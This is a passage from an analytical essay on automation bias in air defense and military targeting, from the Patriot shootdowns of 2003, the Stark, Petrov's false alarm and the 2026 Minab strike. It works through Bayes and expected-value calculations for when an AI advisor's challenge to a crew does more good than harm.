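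The accounts also disagree about what the radar detected. CENTCOM concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was no missile. The Patriot interceptor turns on its own seeker as it nears the target, and on Hawley's account the seeker found the Hornet while searching for the nonexistent missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so a firm answer is unlikely. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had spent the weeks before the invasion with the battalion but relied on unnamed Army sources for the shootdown.

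Whether checking the contact's speed could have helped depends on which account is right. Riggs's sources said that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the contact was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone looked. The check might have saved White if the radar was tracking the Hornet. If the track was false, the speed reading came from that same track and could have looked like a missile's.

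Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had time to check. Its screen showed the second Hornet first as an unknown contact and then, suddenly, as a ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. This account depends on Riggs's unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the official findings. It still suggests that soldiers with the same equipment could overrule the label when they had time to check the flight data.

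Many people had known for weeks that the labels could be wrong. Before the invasion, Riggs's team saw false missile tracks on the battalion's screens, and once saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the team they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report later noted that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

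### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

During the invasion, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 18 percent of the engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft. The record looks much better when measured against the 41,000 coalition sorties, with one aircraft shot down in roughly 20,500 flights.

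A pilot would take more reassurance from the second figure than a crew about to fire should take from the first. The Defense Science Board estimated that about sixty batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare misclassification could be expected somewhere.

The Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But the Board criticized the Army for using a largely automatic system, suited to heavy missile attacks, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. It asked for more operator control, which would require different software, displays and training.

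Too much caution was also dangerous. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. They did not fire again during the campaign. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there is often too little time to ask permission to engage one.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defense artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and fall reading the inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

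Their explanation begins long before the war, with Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a system the United States built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where far more aircraft can be mistaken for missiles, and its rules handled ambiguous contacts badly. Operational tests had revealed the misclassifications, but the findings did not reach training or procedures. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its units developed a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in words Hawley quotes.

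The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them mainly in set routines, and its own board of inquiry criticized this emphasis on "rote drills". Such training could make a crew fast and confident without teaching it when the computer tended to be wrong. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. He had some stake in this diagnosis because he had warned the Army about much of it in a 1992 paper. However, the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board made similar criticisms.

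Hawley's main remedy was to build crews' expertise. Crews would practice on difficult cases under instructors who were good at the job, and learn to think through unfamiliar situations instead of running a drill. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley also wanted soldiers to stay in their posts longer, because reaching even an intermediate level of skill takes several years.

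The Army adopted parts of this. It began teaching crews to query the system's classifications, and it added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent to each engagement. But Hawley reported in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that units could acquire new training equipment without much change in how they taught. His team's own approach had produced good results with soldiers from an operational unit, but there was little follow-up. By 2017 training was still not much longer, and crews in software tests were still having incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as expected.

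By then Hawley doubted that training alone could solve the problem. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly in the last minute, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for that job. The Tornado case supports his doubt. A more expert crew might have known that the missile criteria were too broad and that a silent transponder proved little, but they would still have seen a missile symbol heading toward them, with a minute to decide and no direct line to headquarters.

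### Would a second machine have helped?

The Army had trained the operators at these batteries to accept a machine's assessment, and an AI advisor would have given them a second one. They would probably have fired with more confidence if the advisor had agreed with Patriot's label. If it had disagreed, they would have had less than a minute to choose between the two machines, and their training had not prepared them to choose the advisor over Patriot.

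Whether the advisor would have disagreed depends on where it got its information. If it had seen only the battery's own track of the Tornado, it would have found a contact that met the criteria and did not answer IFF, and it would have agreed. Similarly, on 2 April, the people at two batteries and a command center took each other's reports of a missile as confirmation. Because they used the same kind of radar and software and shared what they saw, their three reports were much weaker evidence than three independent sightings would have been.

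Agreement between two checks can be much weaker evidence when the same cause can make both fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each check is wrong once in 100 times. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 times. If half of each check's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as interference or overly broad criteria, both will be wrong about once in 200 times, fifty times as often. The operator sees two agreeing reports in either case and cannot tell from the reports alone whether the checks share a cause of error.

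An advisor's challenge has the same weakness. It is worth little if it relies on the same sensor, database or model as the claim it tests, unless the error arose after that shared source. An advisor using the Vincennes's own radar could therefore still have corrected its crew. The Patriot error was in the classification or in the track itself. The underlying speed and altitude might have exposed a wrong classification, but the advisor would have needed a different sensor to detect a false track.

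Nobody can be sure beforehand which part will fail, so it would help if the advisor's message included its source. An operator should give less weight to "Speed fits a missile, same radar" than to "Airborne radar sees an aircraft here." But in 2003 an advisor would have had trouble sending the second message, however good its AI model was. The Defense Science Board found that the links needed to match tracks between Patriot, airborne radar planes and Aegis ships were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

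An advisor could have given the crew some useful information without an outside link during the engagement. Before the Tornado returned, it could have stored the published approach procedures for Ali Al Salem and detected that the battery had no Mode 1 codes. With seconds left, it could have said, "Fits an aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem. Missing IFF reply is weak evidence." That would have given the crew a specific reason to doubt the symbol, though it would not have ruled out a missile.

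On 2 April the most useful message to the tactical director might have been about the launchers: "Batteries are in automatic. Ready will fire." He apparently did not know this or had forgotten it. The advisor would have needed to know only the state of the batteries to send the message, and it would have been correct whatever the contact was. The advisor could also have sent it earlier, when commanders adopted the standby arrangement and had time to think about it.

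### The Chinese ship

A threat expectation can also come from an intelligence report, and analysts now use AI to prepare some of these. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept it. The report was wrong, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relied on unnamed sources.

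AI's part in the mistake is unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays CNN's account, an analyst misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. Some headlines went further and called the report AI-generated. The analyst may have accepted a wrong answer from a model, or made the mistake first and used the model to write it up.

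Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. Because an interception takes time to prepare, people had a chance to catch the mistake. A Patriot crew would not have had that chance. It was still a narrow escape, since forces were already preparing to act.

An advisor could have helped earlier if it had been able to examine the evidence behind the claim about the cargo. Asking a second model whether the finished report sounded plausible would have been a poor substitute, because the report had already sounded plausible enough to start a military operation.

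### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Bloomberg later reported that at least 123 children were killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The school was a planned target, so nobody had to identify it in seconds. CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school, according to sources briefed on the preliminary findings and cited by Military Times via CNN. The military believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This criticism is easier to make here than in the case of the Patriot batteries, because staff could have looked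 for newer evidence without risking being hit by an incoming missile.

The staff did face pressure from the number of targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff could have prepared many of these targets well before the war, so the strike rate doesn't show how long they had to check each one, but checking them all properly would still have taken a lot of work. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported former officials' view that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

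An intelligence analyst had written a note saying that the site was a school, but the people preparing the strike missed it. Investigators also found that the relevant systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon's target-development software also contained alerts telling staff to recheck outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings of this kind for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

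The alerts were justified, but the age of a database entry is no particular reason to think it is wrong. If many entries are old, staff in a hurry may come to treat such alerts as routine. The analyst's note was much stronger evidence because it contradicted the entry and described what was actually there. A single message could have combined the two: "Entry is out of date. Analyst reports a school at this site." Staff could still have ignored it, but they would have seen that a school was reported there.

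Sources disagree about how far AI was to blame. In March, US officials said that investigators had examined AI's possible role and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

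In September Bloomberg reported a different emphasis, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that had not been released. The officials listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly anti-administration newsletter, relayed these findings under a headline that mentioned only AI.

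These accounts can mostly be reconciled. The outdated entry appears to have been an old human failure, and an official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers. But AI could have contributed without inventing the target. If staff relied on software for work that analysts used to do by hand, they may have lost a step at which someone would have looked at a recent picture of the site. It is hard to judge how much this mattered because the review has not been released.

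The Decoder reports that more AI is supposed to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. Maven or a similar system could compare a target's entry with other records and flag any inconsistency. This seems a good use for an advisor, because there is usually time to investigate a challenge to a planned target, and a mistaken challenge would often only take some staff time and delay the strike.

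The comparison would still depend on which records the system could access. If it had checked the Minab entry only against the intelligence the entry was based on, it would have found no inconsistency. Old satellite imagery might also have matched the entry. To catch the mistake, the system would have needed the analyst's note or an image recent enough to show the school.

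## Weighing an alarm against what was known before it

The Patriot crews of 2003 fired because they accepted a machine's false report of a missile. Twenty years earlier, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defense forces, rejected a false report of a nuclear attack. He had reasons as well as intuition, though people usually tell his story as intuition beating a computer. Those reasons show how an operator can combine an alarm with what he believed before it sounded.

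### Petrov and the Oko satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The Soviet Union already had radars that could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon, which gave its leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do. It hoped the satellites would extend that to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001).

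The fullest account of that night comes from David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for The Washington Post and later wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race. In Korducki's (2025) retelling, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, a siren sounded, a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the computer rated its report of one American missile as highly reliable. More reports followed, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Most accounts give a total of five reported launches, but The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, which quotes Petrov, gives six.

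Petrov told Hoffman that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he judged it false and reported this to his superiors. He gave three main reasons. First, he had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were far too few. Second, he distrusted the satellite system, which he knew well because his regular job was to improve its software. It had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Third, the ground radars showed nothing. He was still far from sure, and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, according to the London think tank Chatham House.

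The missing radar confirmation was probably the weakest of Petrov's reasons. The warning times that Forden and colleagues give imply that the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. The lack of confirmation in the first five minutes was therefore almost no evidence of a false alarm, although it would have become strong evidence later.

Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that when it sounded, the satellite on watch was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, producing a glare that looked like a missile's exhaust. As other clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to avoid such reflections, but near the equinox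 that angle made them much stronger. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that viewed the same fields from a different direction.

### How much depended on Petrov

Accounts differ on whether the alert had already left the bunker. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says that Petrov refused to pass it to his superiors. Hoffman reported that it had gone automatically to the General Staff, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, says on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the system sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. Automatic transmission seems more likely, because Petrov's own account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. In that case his position resembled an advisor's, because his superiors already had the alarm and he gave them a reason not to believe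 it.

Podvig admires what Petrov did but doubts that he averted a war on his own. At least three levels of command stood above the bunker, and Podvig is certain that someone there would have recognized the alarm as false. He also argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on a warning alone. If nobody had caught the error, its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that made a launch possible, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles.

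Podvig's version is more convincing because he gives much more detail about the procedures. But in the earlier article he and his co-authors had called the launch arrangements unclear, and he still accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It starts from the prior, which is the chance one gave to something before seeing the evidence. For an alarm, one also needs the chance that it sounds during a real attack and the chance that it sounds when there is none:

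chance of attack given alarm = (prior × chance of alarm if attack) ÷ [(prior × chance of alarm if attack) + ((1 − prior) × chance of alarm if no attack)]

These figures are invented, since nobody has reliable ones for nuclear attacks. Suppose the prior chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is an attack and 0.001 if there is not. Over ten million such nights, the alarm would sound for 95 of 100 attacks and on about 10,000 nights without an attack. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is 95 in about 10,095, or 0.9%. That is more than 900 times the prior chance, but an attack is still very unlikely.

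Now suppose the computer reports only five missiles, which has a probability of 0.05 in a real attack and 0.9 in a false alarm. About 5 of the 95 real alarms would report five missiles, and so would about 9,000 of the false ones, so the chance of an attack falls to about 0.05%.

An officer who thinks war is close might start with a prior of 1 in 100 for an attack on any given night. In 10,000 such nights, he would expect 100 attacks, 95 of which would set off the alarm, and only about 10 false alarms.

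| Prior chance of attack | After the alarm | After learning that it shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 35% |

Two officers with these priors could look at the same panel, reason correctly and still disagree completely. A threat expectation is a prior, so an advisor that only repeats what the panel shows will not settle their disagreement. It has to ask why one officer thinks an attack is a thousand times as likely as the other does.

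In both rows, the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 53, because the alarm multiplies them by 950 and the small number of missiles divides them by 18. On these figures, an officer would have had to start with a prior of about 1 in 54 to end at Petrov's 50/50. Petrov called the odds even but still reported a false alarm, so he was presumably also considering the consequences of each possible mistake.

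His distrust of the satellites affects a different part of the calculation, the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. If that chance is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 91% in the table becomes 49% and the 35% becomes about 5%. An operator who knows a system's faults can therefore reach a very different probability from one who knows only its official reliability.

The "only five missiles" argument assumed that an American attack would begin with many more. But Soviet leaders also feared a sudden strike meant to kill them before they could respond, and such a strike might have begun with a few missiles. If half of real attacks would look like that at first, the 35% rises to 84%. An advisor should question this kind of assumption as readily as the prior.

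Like the matching Patriot reports in 2003, the five reported launches probably shared a cause and should not count as five separate alarms.

Petrov was fortunate that the false attack was small, because his argument about numbers would have made a large one seem more likely to be real. On 9 November 1979, as Forden recounts, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the screens showed a massive Soviet strike. The officers on duty checked the raw data from the warning satellites and radars, found no missiles and canceled the alert within minutes. Officers did the same in June 1980, when a faulty chip made the displays jump from two missiles to none and then to 200.

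A check of this kind can persuade even someone who expects war that an alarm is probably false. Suppose independent sensors would miss a real attack of that size one time in 100 and would almost never report one that wasn't there. If they show nothing, the officer who put the chance of an attack at 91% after the alarm should lower it to about 9%.

### Where the Soviet expectation came from

Soviet officers in 1983 had grounds to think a surprise nuclear attack was more likely than usual. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), Soviet intelligence had been on alert for signs of one since 1981 and had a special program, RYAN, to collect them. But Chatham House notes that the program's reports were often inflated and inaccurate, and that they created a demand for more reports. To that extent, the expectation of an attack was producing its own evidence, and someone who counted the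 reports would have believed an attack was becoming more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington.

Just over three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet radar had been following an American reconnaissance plane nearby, lost it and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, which should have counted as evidence that it was not a spy plane, but the report did not worry the controllers on the ground.

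### The Stark

The crew of the US frigate Stark made the opposite mistake. On 17 May 1987, in the Persian Gulf, an Iraqi Mirage jet hit the ship with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for about an hour and never fired a weapon.

They had some reason to think it harmless. The United States regarded Iraq, which was at war with Iran, almost as an ally. Iraqi jets had flown about 330 missions of this kind in nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither side had attacked an American warship, according to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day.

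That record did not justify ruling out an attack. By a common rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 330 missions, that is about 1 in 110. The record is even weaker evidence because missions that went nowhere near an American ship should not count.

The crew had also heard more careful advice. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated the attack, reported that a briefer had called a deliberate attack on an American warship improbable but an indiscriminate one a significant danger (U.S. Navy, 2018, released in redacted form). An intelligence message dated the day before the attack repeated the point. Even so, Sharp found that Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the watch, gave little or no credence to the possibility of an indiscriminate attack. The watch assumed that the jet would pass no closer than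 11 nautical miles and prepared to take notes for a routine report.

At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would come within four miles. At about the same time, the jet's radar locked onto the Stark for several seconds. A minute later the operator asked to send a radio warning, and Moncrief told him to wait. At 21:05 the jet turned toward the ship from 32.5 miles away, and nobody noticed for about two minutes. By then the pilot was firing the first missile. A lookout saw the flash but at first reported it as something on the surface. An audible alarm for incoming missiles might have helped, but the sailor at that console said he had switched it off because it went off too easily.

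Suppose, using invented figures, that Moncrief had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and that an attacker was 90 times as likely as a passing jet to turn straight toward the ship. After the turn, the chance of an attack would have been about 8%. That would have been a good reason to radio a warning, arm the decoys and turn the ship so that its weapons had a clear line of fire, though a poor reason to shoot down a friendly country's jet. Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer Coontz had taken all of these precautions and also put a missile on the launcher when a Mirage approached, even though the jet never turned toward them.

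The crew's radar track would have been enough for an advisor on the Stark to warn them. At 21:05 it could have said, "Iraqi jet has turned toward us, 32 miles out and inside Exocet range."

### The Opana radar report

On 7 December 1941, two Army privates at the Opana radar station on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft 137 miles to the north at 7:02 a.m., according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. They reported it to the information center at Fort Shafter. The only officer there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot on his second shift with almost no training for the job. He told them not to worry. Japanese aircraft began attacking Pearl Harbor and the airfields around it a little over half an hour later.

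Tyler thought the aircraft were American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland, though nobody had told him that a flight was due. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* explains that a friend in the bomber force had once told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music nonstop to guide bombers in, and Tyler had heard such music on his drive to work. His inference was sensible, but the evidence was too weak to justify dismissing what the operators called the largest blip they had ever seen.

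In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, Tyler said he had thought the bombers were "off course" and perhaps working out some problem. He seems to have noticed that the contact fitted his expectation badly, then found an explanation that let him keep the expectation. He testified after the attack, so he may have remembered more doubt than he felt at the time.

An advisor with the bombers' flight plan could have compared their number and course with the radar plot. Without the plan, it could at least have pointed out that nobody had confirmed the flight. Tyler told the commission that nobody was standing by that morning, so it is unclear how much a warning would have achieved. Several boards of inquiry later cleared him of negligence.

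### How the Stark shaped the rules for the Vincennes

The day after the attack on the Stark, President Reagan warned Iraq and Iran that American ships would fire on their planes at a hint of hostile intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ship Deaths at 28; Iraq, Iran Warned*. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. In his comments in the U.S. Department of Defense report on the Vincennes, Admiral Crowe wrote that the new rules made clear to commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding and that they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and people.

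Much of this was a change of emphasis. Under the rules in force when the Stark was hit, the Navy already did not intend to "absorb a first attack", and Sharp had found those rules sufficient for the crew to defend itself. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) describes a further change in April 1988 that did give captains new authority to engage Iranian warships attacking neutral merchant ships.

The Vincennes was operating under these rules when it shot down the airliner, less than fourteen months after the attack on the Stark. A later U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement quotes the shootdown's investigators, who mentioned "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors to consider.

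The attack on the Stark was good evidence that a jet might fire on an American ship without warning, but it gave no information about how many of the aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas were airliners. It also affected the later decision by leading crews to expect more attacks and by encouraging captains to fire on less proof. Each change can be defended separately, but a crew that makes both in response to the same attack may overreact to it.

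### Questioning the expectation in both directions

An advisor built only to doubt threats would have supported Petrov, and it might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. It would also have agreed with Moncrief that the jet would fly past and with Tyler that the planes were friendly. Most contacts are harmless, so it would usually have been right, and operators would have come to rely on it.

An advisor should therefore question an expectation that no attack is coming as readily as an expectation that one is. It can ask what the expectation is based on, how old that information is and whether several reports come from a single source. Tyler relied on some radio music, and the Stark's crew relied on a record of Iraqi flights that was far from enough to show the flights were safe.

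Keeping the prior separate from the new evidence would also help. An advisor may have no better idea than the crew whether a war is about to start, but it may be able to judge that a jet's turn toward the ship makes an attack much more likely than it was a minute ago. If the advisor reports the two separately, the crew can see whether they disagree with it about the jet or about the war. Some of this work can be done before there is any hurry. At the start of a watch, the crew of the Stark could have decided which movements would make them stop treating an Iraqi jet as harmless, and an advisor could have watched for those movements.

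The advisor's own prior needs the same scrutiny. An advisor that had learned its base rates from nine months of Iraqi flights would have shared the Stark crew's expectation, and it might have expressed it as a very small, precise and unjustified probability of attack.

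## When a challenge does more good than harm

An advisor that can question a crew's expectation in either direction still has to decide whether to speak. When the crew is about to fire, a message takes attention from other contacts and may stop a shot that should go ahead. An expected-value calculation, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, can compare those harms with the lives a challenge might save.

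### A rule for one shot

Suppose a crew will fire at a contact unless the advisor speaks. Six quantities matter:

- q, the chance that the contact is hostile, given everything the advisor knows
- F, the loss from hitting a harmless contact
- M, the loss from sparing an attacker
- a, the chance that a challenge stops the shot if the contact is harmless
- b, the chance that a challenge stops the shot if the contact is hostile
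- c, the cost of the attention and delay, which the crew pays either way

If the contact is harmless, the challenge avoids the loss F with probability a. If it is hostile, the challenge causes the loss M with probability b. On average, then:

value of speaking = (1 − q)aF − qbM − c

The advisor should speak when the challenge's value is above zero. Let F be 300 and M be 40, roughly the numbers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 and on the Stark. The other figures are invented, with a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and c = 2. Here a is a little higher than b because a crew that looks again at a harmless contact is more likely to find a reason to hold fire. At q = 0.2, the challenge saves 96 lives on average but loses 2.4 through spared attackers and 2 through distraction, so its value is 91.6. The value falls to zero near q = 0.89 and is −7.4 at q = 0.95.

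On these figures, the advisor should often speak up even when the operator is probably right about the contact. At q = 0.8, four out of five such challenges would be false, but the value of challenging is still 12.4 because firing has an expected loss of 60 and holding fire an expected loss of 32. The crew is right about what the contact probably is, but not sure enough to shoot given the stakes. The advisor would mislead them if it implied that the contact was probably an airliner.

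If we ignore c, speaking does more good than harm when the odds that the contact is hostile are below (a ÷ b) × (F ÷ M). In the example, that threshold is 1.33 × 7.5, or 10 to 1, and most of it comes from the stakes, F ÷ M. A message that helped the crew tell whether the contact was hostile would raise a relative to b, which would raise the threshold.

The calculation covers a single shot, so it leaves out the chance that a crew will stop listening after several false challenges. It also counts every death equally, though a navy might give more weight to its own sailors, or to what happens to other ships if it loses this one. Commanders should make that policy choice before the advisor goes to sea.

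### When the greater danger is to the ship

Now suppose the contact is either a missile closing on a ship, with 300 lives at stake, or a small passenger plane carrying 40 people. F and M swap values, and the other figures stay the same.

| Chance that the contact is hostile | Value of speaking, F = 300 and M = 40 | Value of speaking, F = 40 and M = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 111.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | −7.2 |
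| 0.5 | 52 | −39 |
| 0.95 | −7.4 | −86.7 |

The break-even value of q falls from about 0.89 to about 0.13. At q = 0.2 the contact is still probably harmless, but a challenge does more harm than good because there is a one-in-five chance that the contact is an attacker, and an attacker would kill so many people.

A fighter with two people aboard makes a late challenge even harder to justify. With F at 2, M at 300 and an attention cost of only 0.1, the break-even point is below 0.01, so the advisor would have to be more than 99% sure that the jet was friendly before interrupting. The Gettysburg's crew was in roughly this position when it fired at the Super Hornets. An earlier challenge is easier to justify, mainly because it lowers b. A challenge at 23:00 would have left time to shoot at a real missile. If it had prevented 80% of shots at friendly jets and only 1% of shots at missiles, at an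 attention cost of 0.01, the break-even point would have been about 0.35.

The same reasoning applies to a crew that is about to do nothing, with the two errors reversed. In the earlier illustration, the chance of an attack on the Stark was 8% after the Iraqi jet turned. If a challenge had a 50% chance of saving 40 sailors from a real attack, it would have saved 1.6 lives on average. It would also have carried a small chance of leading the crew to shoot down a harmless pilot, and it would have distracted them only slightly, since they were not busy. The challenge would therefore have been worthwhile even though the odds were more than ten to one against an attack.

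### The last useful moment

A challenge helps only if it arrives early enough for the crew to take it in, check it and stop the shot. Captain Rogers turned the Vincennes's firing key at 06:54:05. If the crew needed three seconds to hear a short message and two to check it on a console, and Rogers needed another seven to learn of it and decide, the message had to arrive by 06:53:53. The first report of a descent came shortly after 06:53:45, so an advisor that waited for this report would have had at most about eight seconds to correct it.

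After that moment, a falls to zero while c remains, so the advisor should stay silent unless speaking might prevent a second shot, as on the Gettysburg.

The advisor will rarely know exactly when the crew will fire. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, worked on decisions of this kind for emergency medicine and the Space Shuttle. Horvitz and Seiver's *Time-Critical Action* distinguishes delays that do steadily more harm as time passes from delays that do almost no harm until a deadline and then a great deal. The deadline may be uncertain. With a missile, there is something close to a deadline, which is the last point at which the crew can intercept it. The crew's decision to fire is less predictable. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles and then waited, and another captain might have fired sooner. An advisor that waited until the last useful moment to speak would often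 miss it.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if one more sensor reading or radio call might change what the advisor does. In the airliner example with q = 0.9, speaking now has a value of −0.8. Suppose a reading due in ten seconds would show a steady climb for 80% of harmless contacts and 10% of attackers. If the advisor waits and speaks only if the reading shows a climb, the average value is 8.2. If the delay halves a, the average is still 3.4. If the reading comes after the last useful moment, it has no value.

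At q = 0.2 the same reading would be useless, because the advisor should speak whatever the result. Waiting would only halve a and cut the value from 91.6 to 43.6. Horvitz and Barry point out more generally in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995) that revealing information has no value if it doesn't change the action. Horvitz and Rutledge's *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991) describes the same choice in an earlier medical system, which could recommend a treatment based on a partial analysis or continue reasoning. They measured the harm from each second's delay in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

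### Research on when to advise

The rule has the same form as one in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and guessed whether to open the calendar. Horvitz compared the value of acting and not acting, both when the user wanted help and when they didn't, and derived how likely it must be that the user wants help before the program should act. This threshold is higher when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because unwanted help is then more disruptive. It can be lower when the user is rushed, because missing help then does more harm. An air defense crew in the last minute before deciding whether to fire is both absorbed and rushed. When hundreds of lives depend on the shot, the harm from missing help probably matters more than the disruption, as long as the message is very short.

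Horvitz also gave the program the middle option of asking the user. Asking does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, but also less good when the user does. An advisor's equivalent might be to suggest another IFF query while the crew prepares to fire. That could be worth doing near the break-even point, where a request to hold fire would be hard to justify.

Horvitz and Barry's own project, Vista, was closer to air defense. It was a system for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from NASA's Mission Control. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, continuing could destroy the Shuttle and stopping could force it to ditch in the ocean. To decide what to display, they estimated how much the information would improve the operator's decision and subtracted the harm caused by the time needed to read it. To model how trainees would interpret the data, experienced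 trainers took the experts' model of the engines and removed distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. Air defense instructors could estimate a and b in a similar way. One version of Vista went into service in 1993, but the display calculations were still in a prototype two years later, and the paper gives no measurement of whether they improved decisions.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice in an experiment with 1,096 people recruited online. Each person estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. For one group, a program looked at each person's first estimate and showed an algorithm's estimate only when the algorithm seemed likely to be more accurate. The program was right about whether to show the estimate 74.1% of the time, whereas always showing it was right 42% of the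 time. People who received selective advice made more accurate predictions than those who always received advice.

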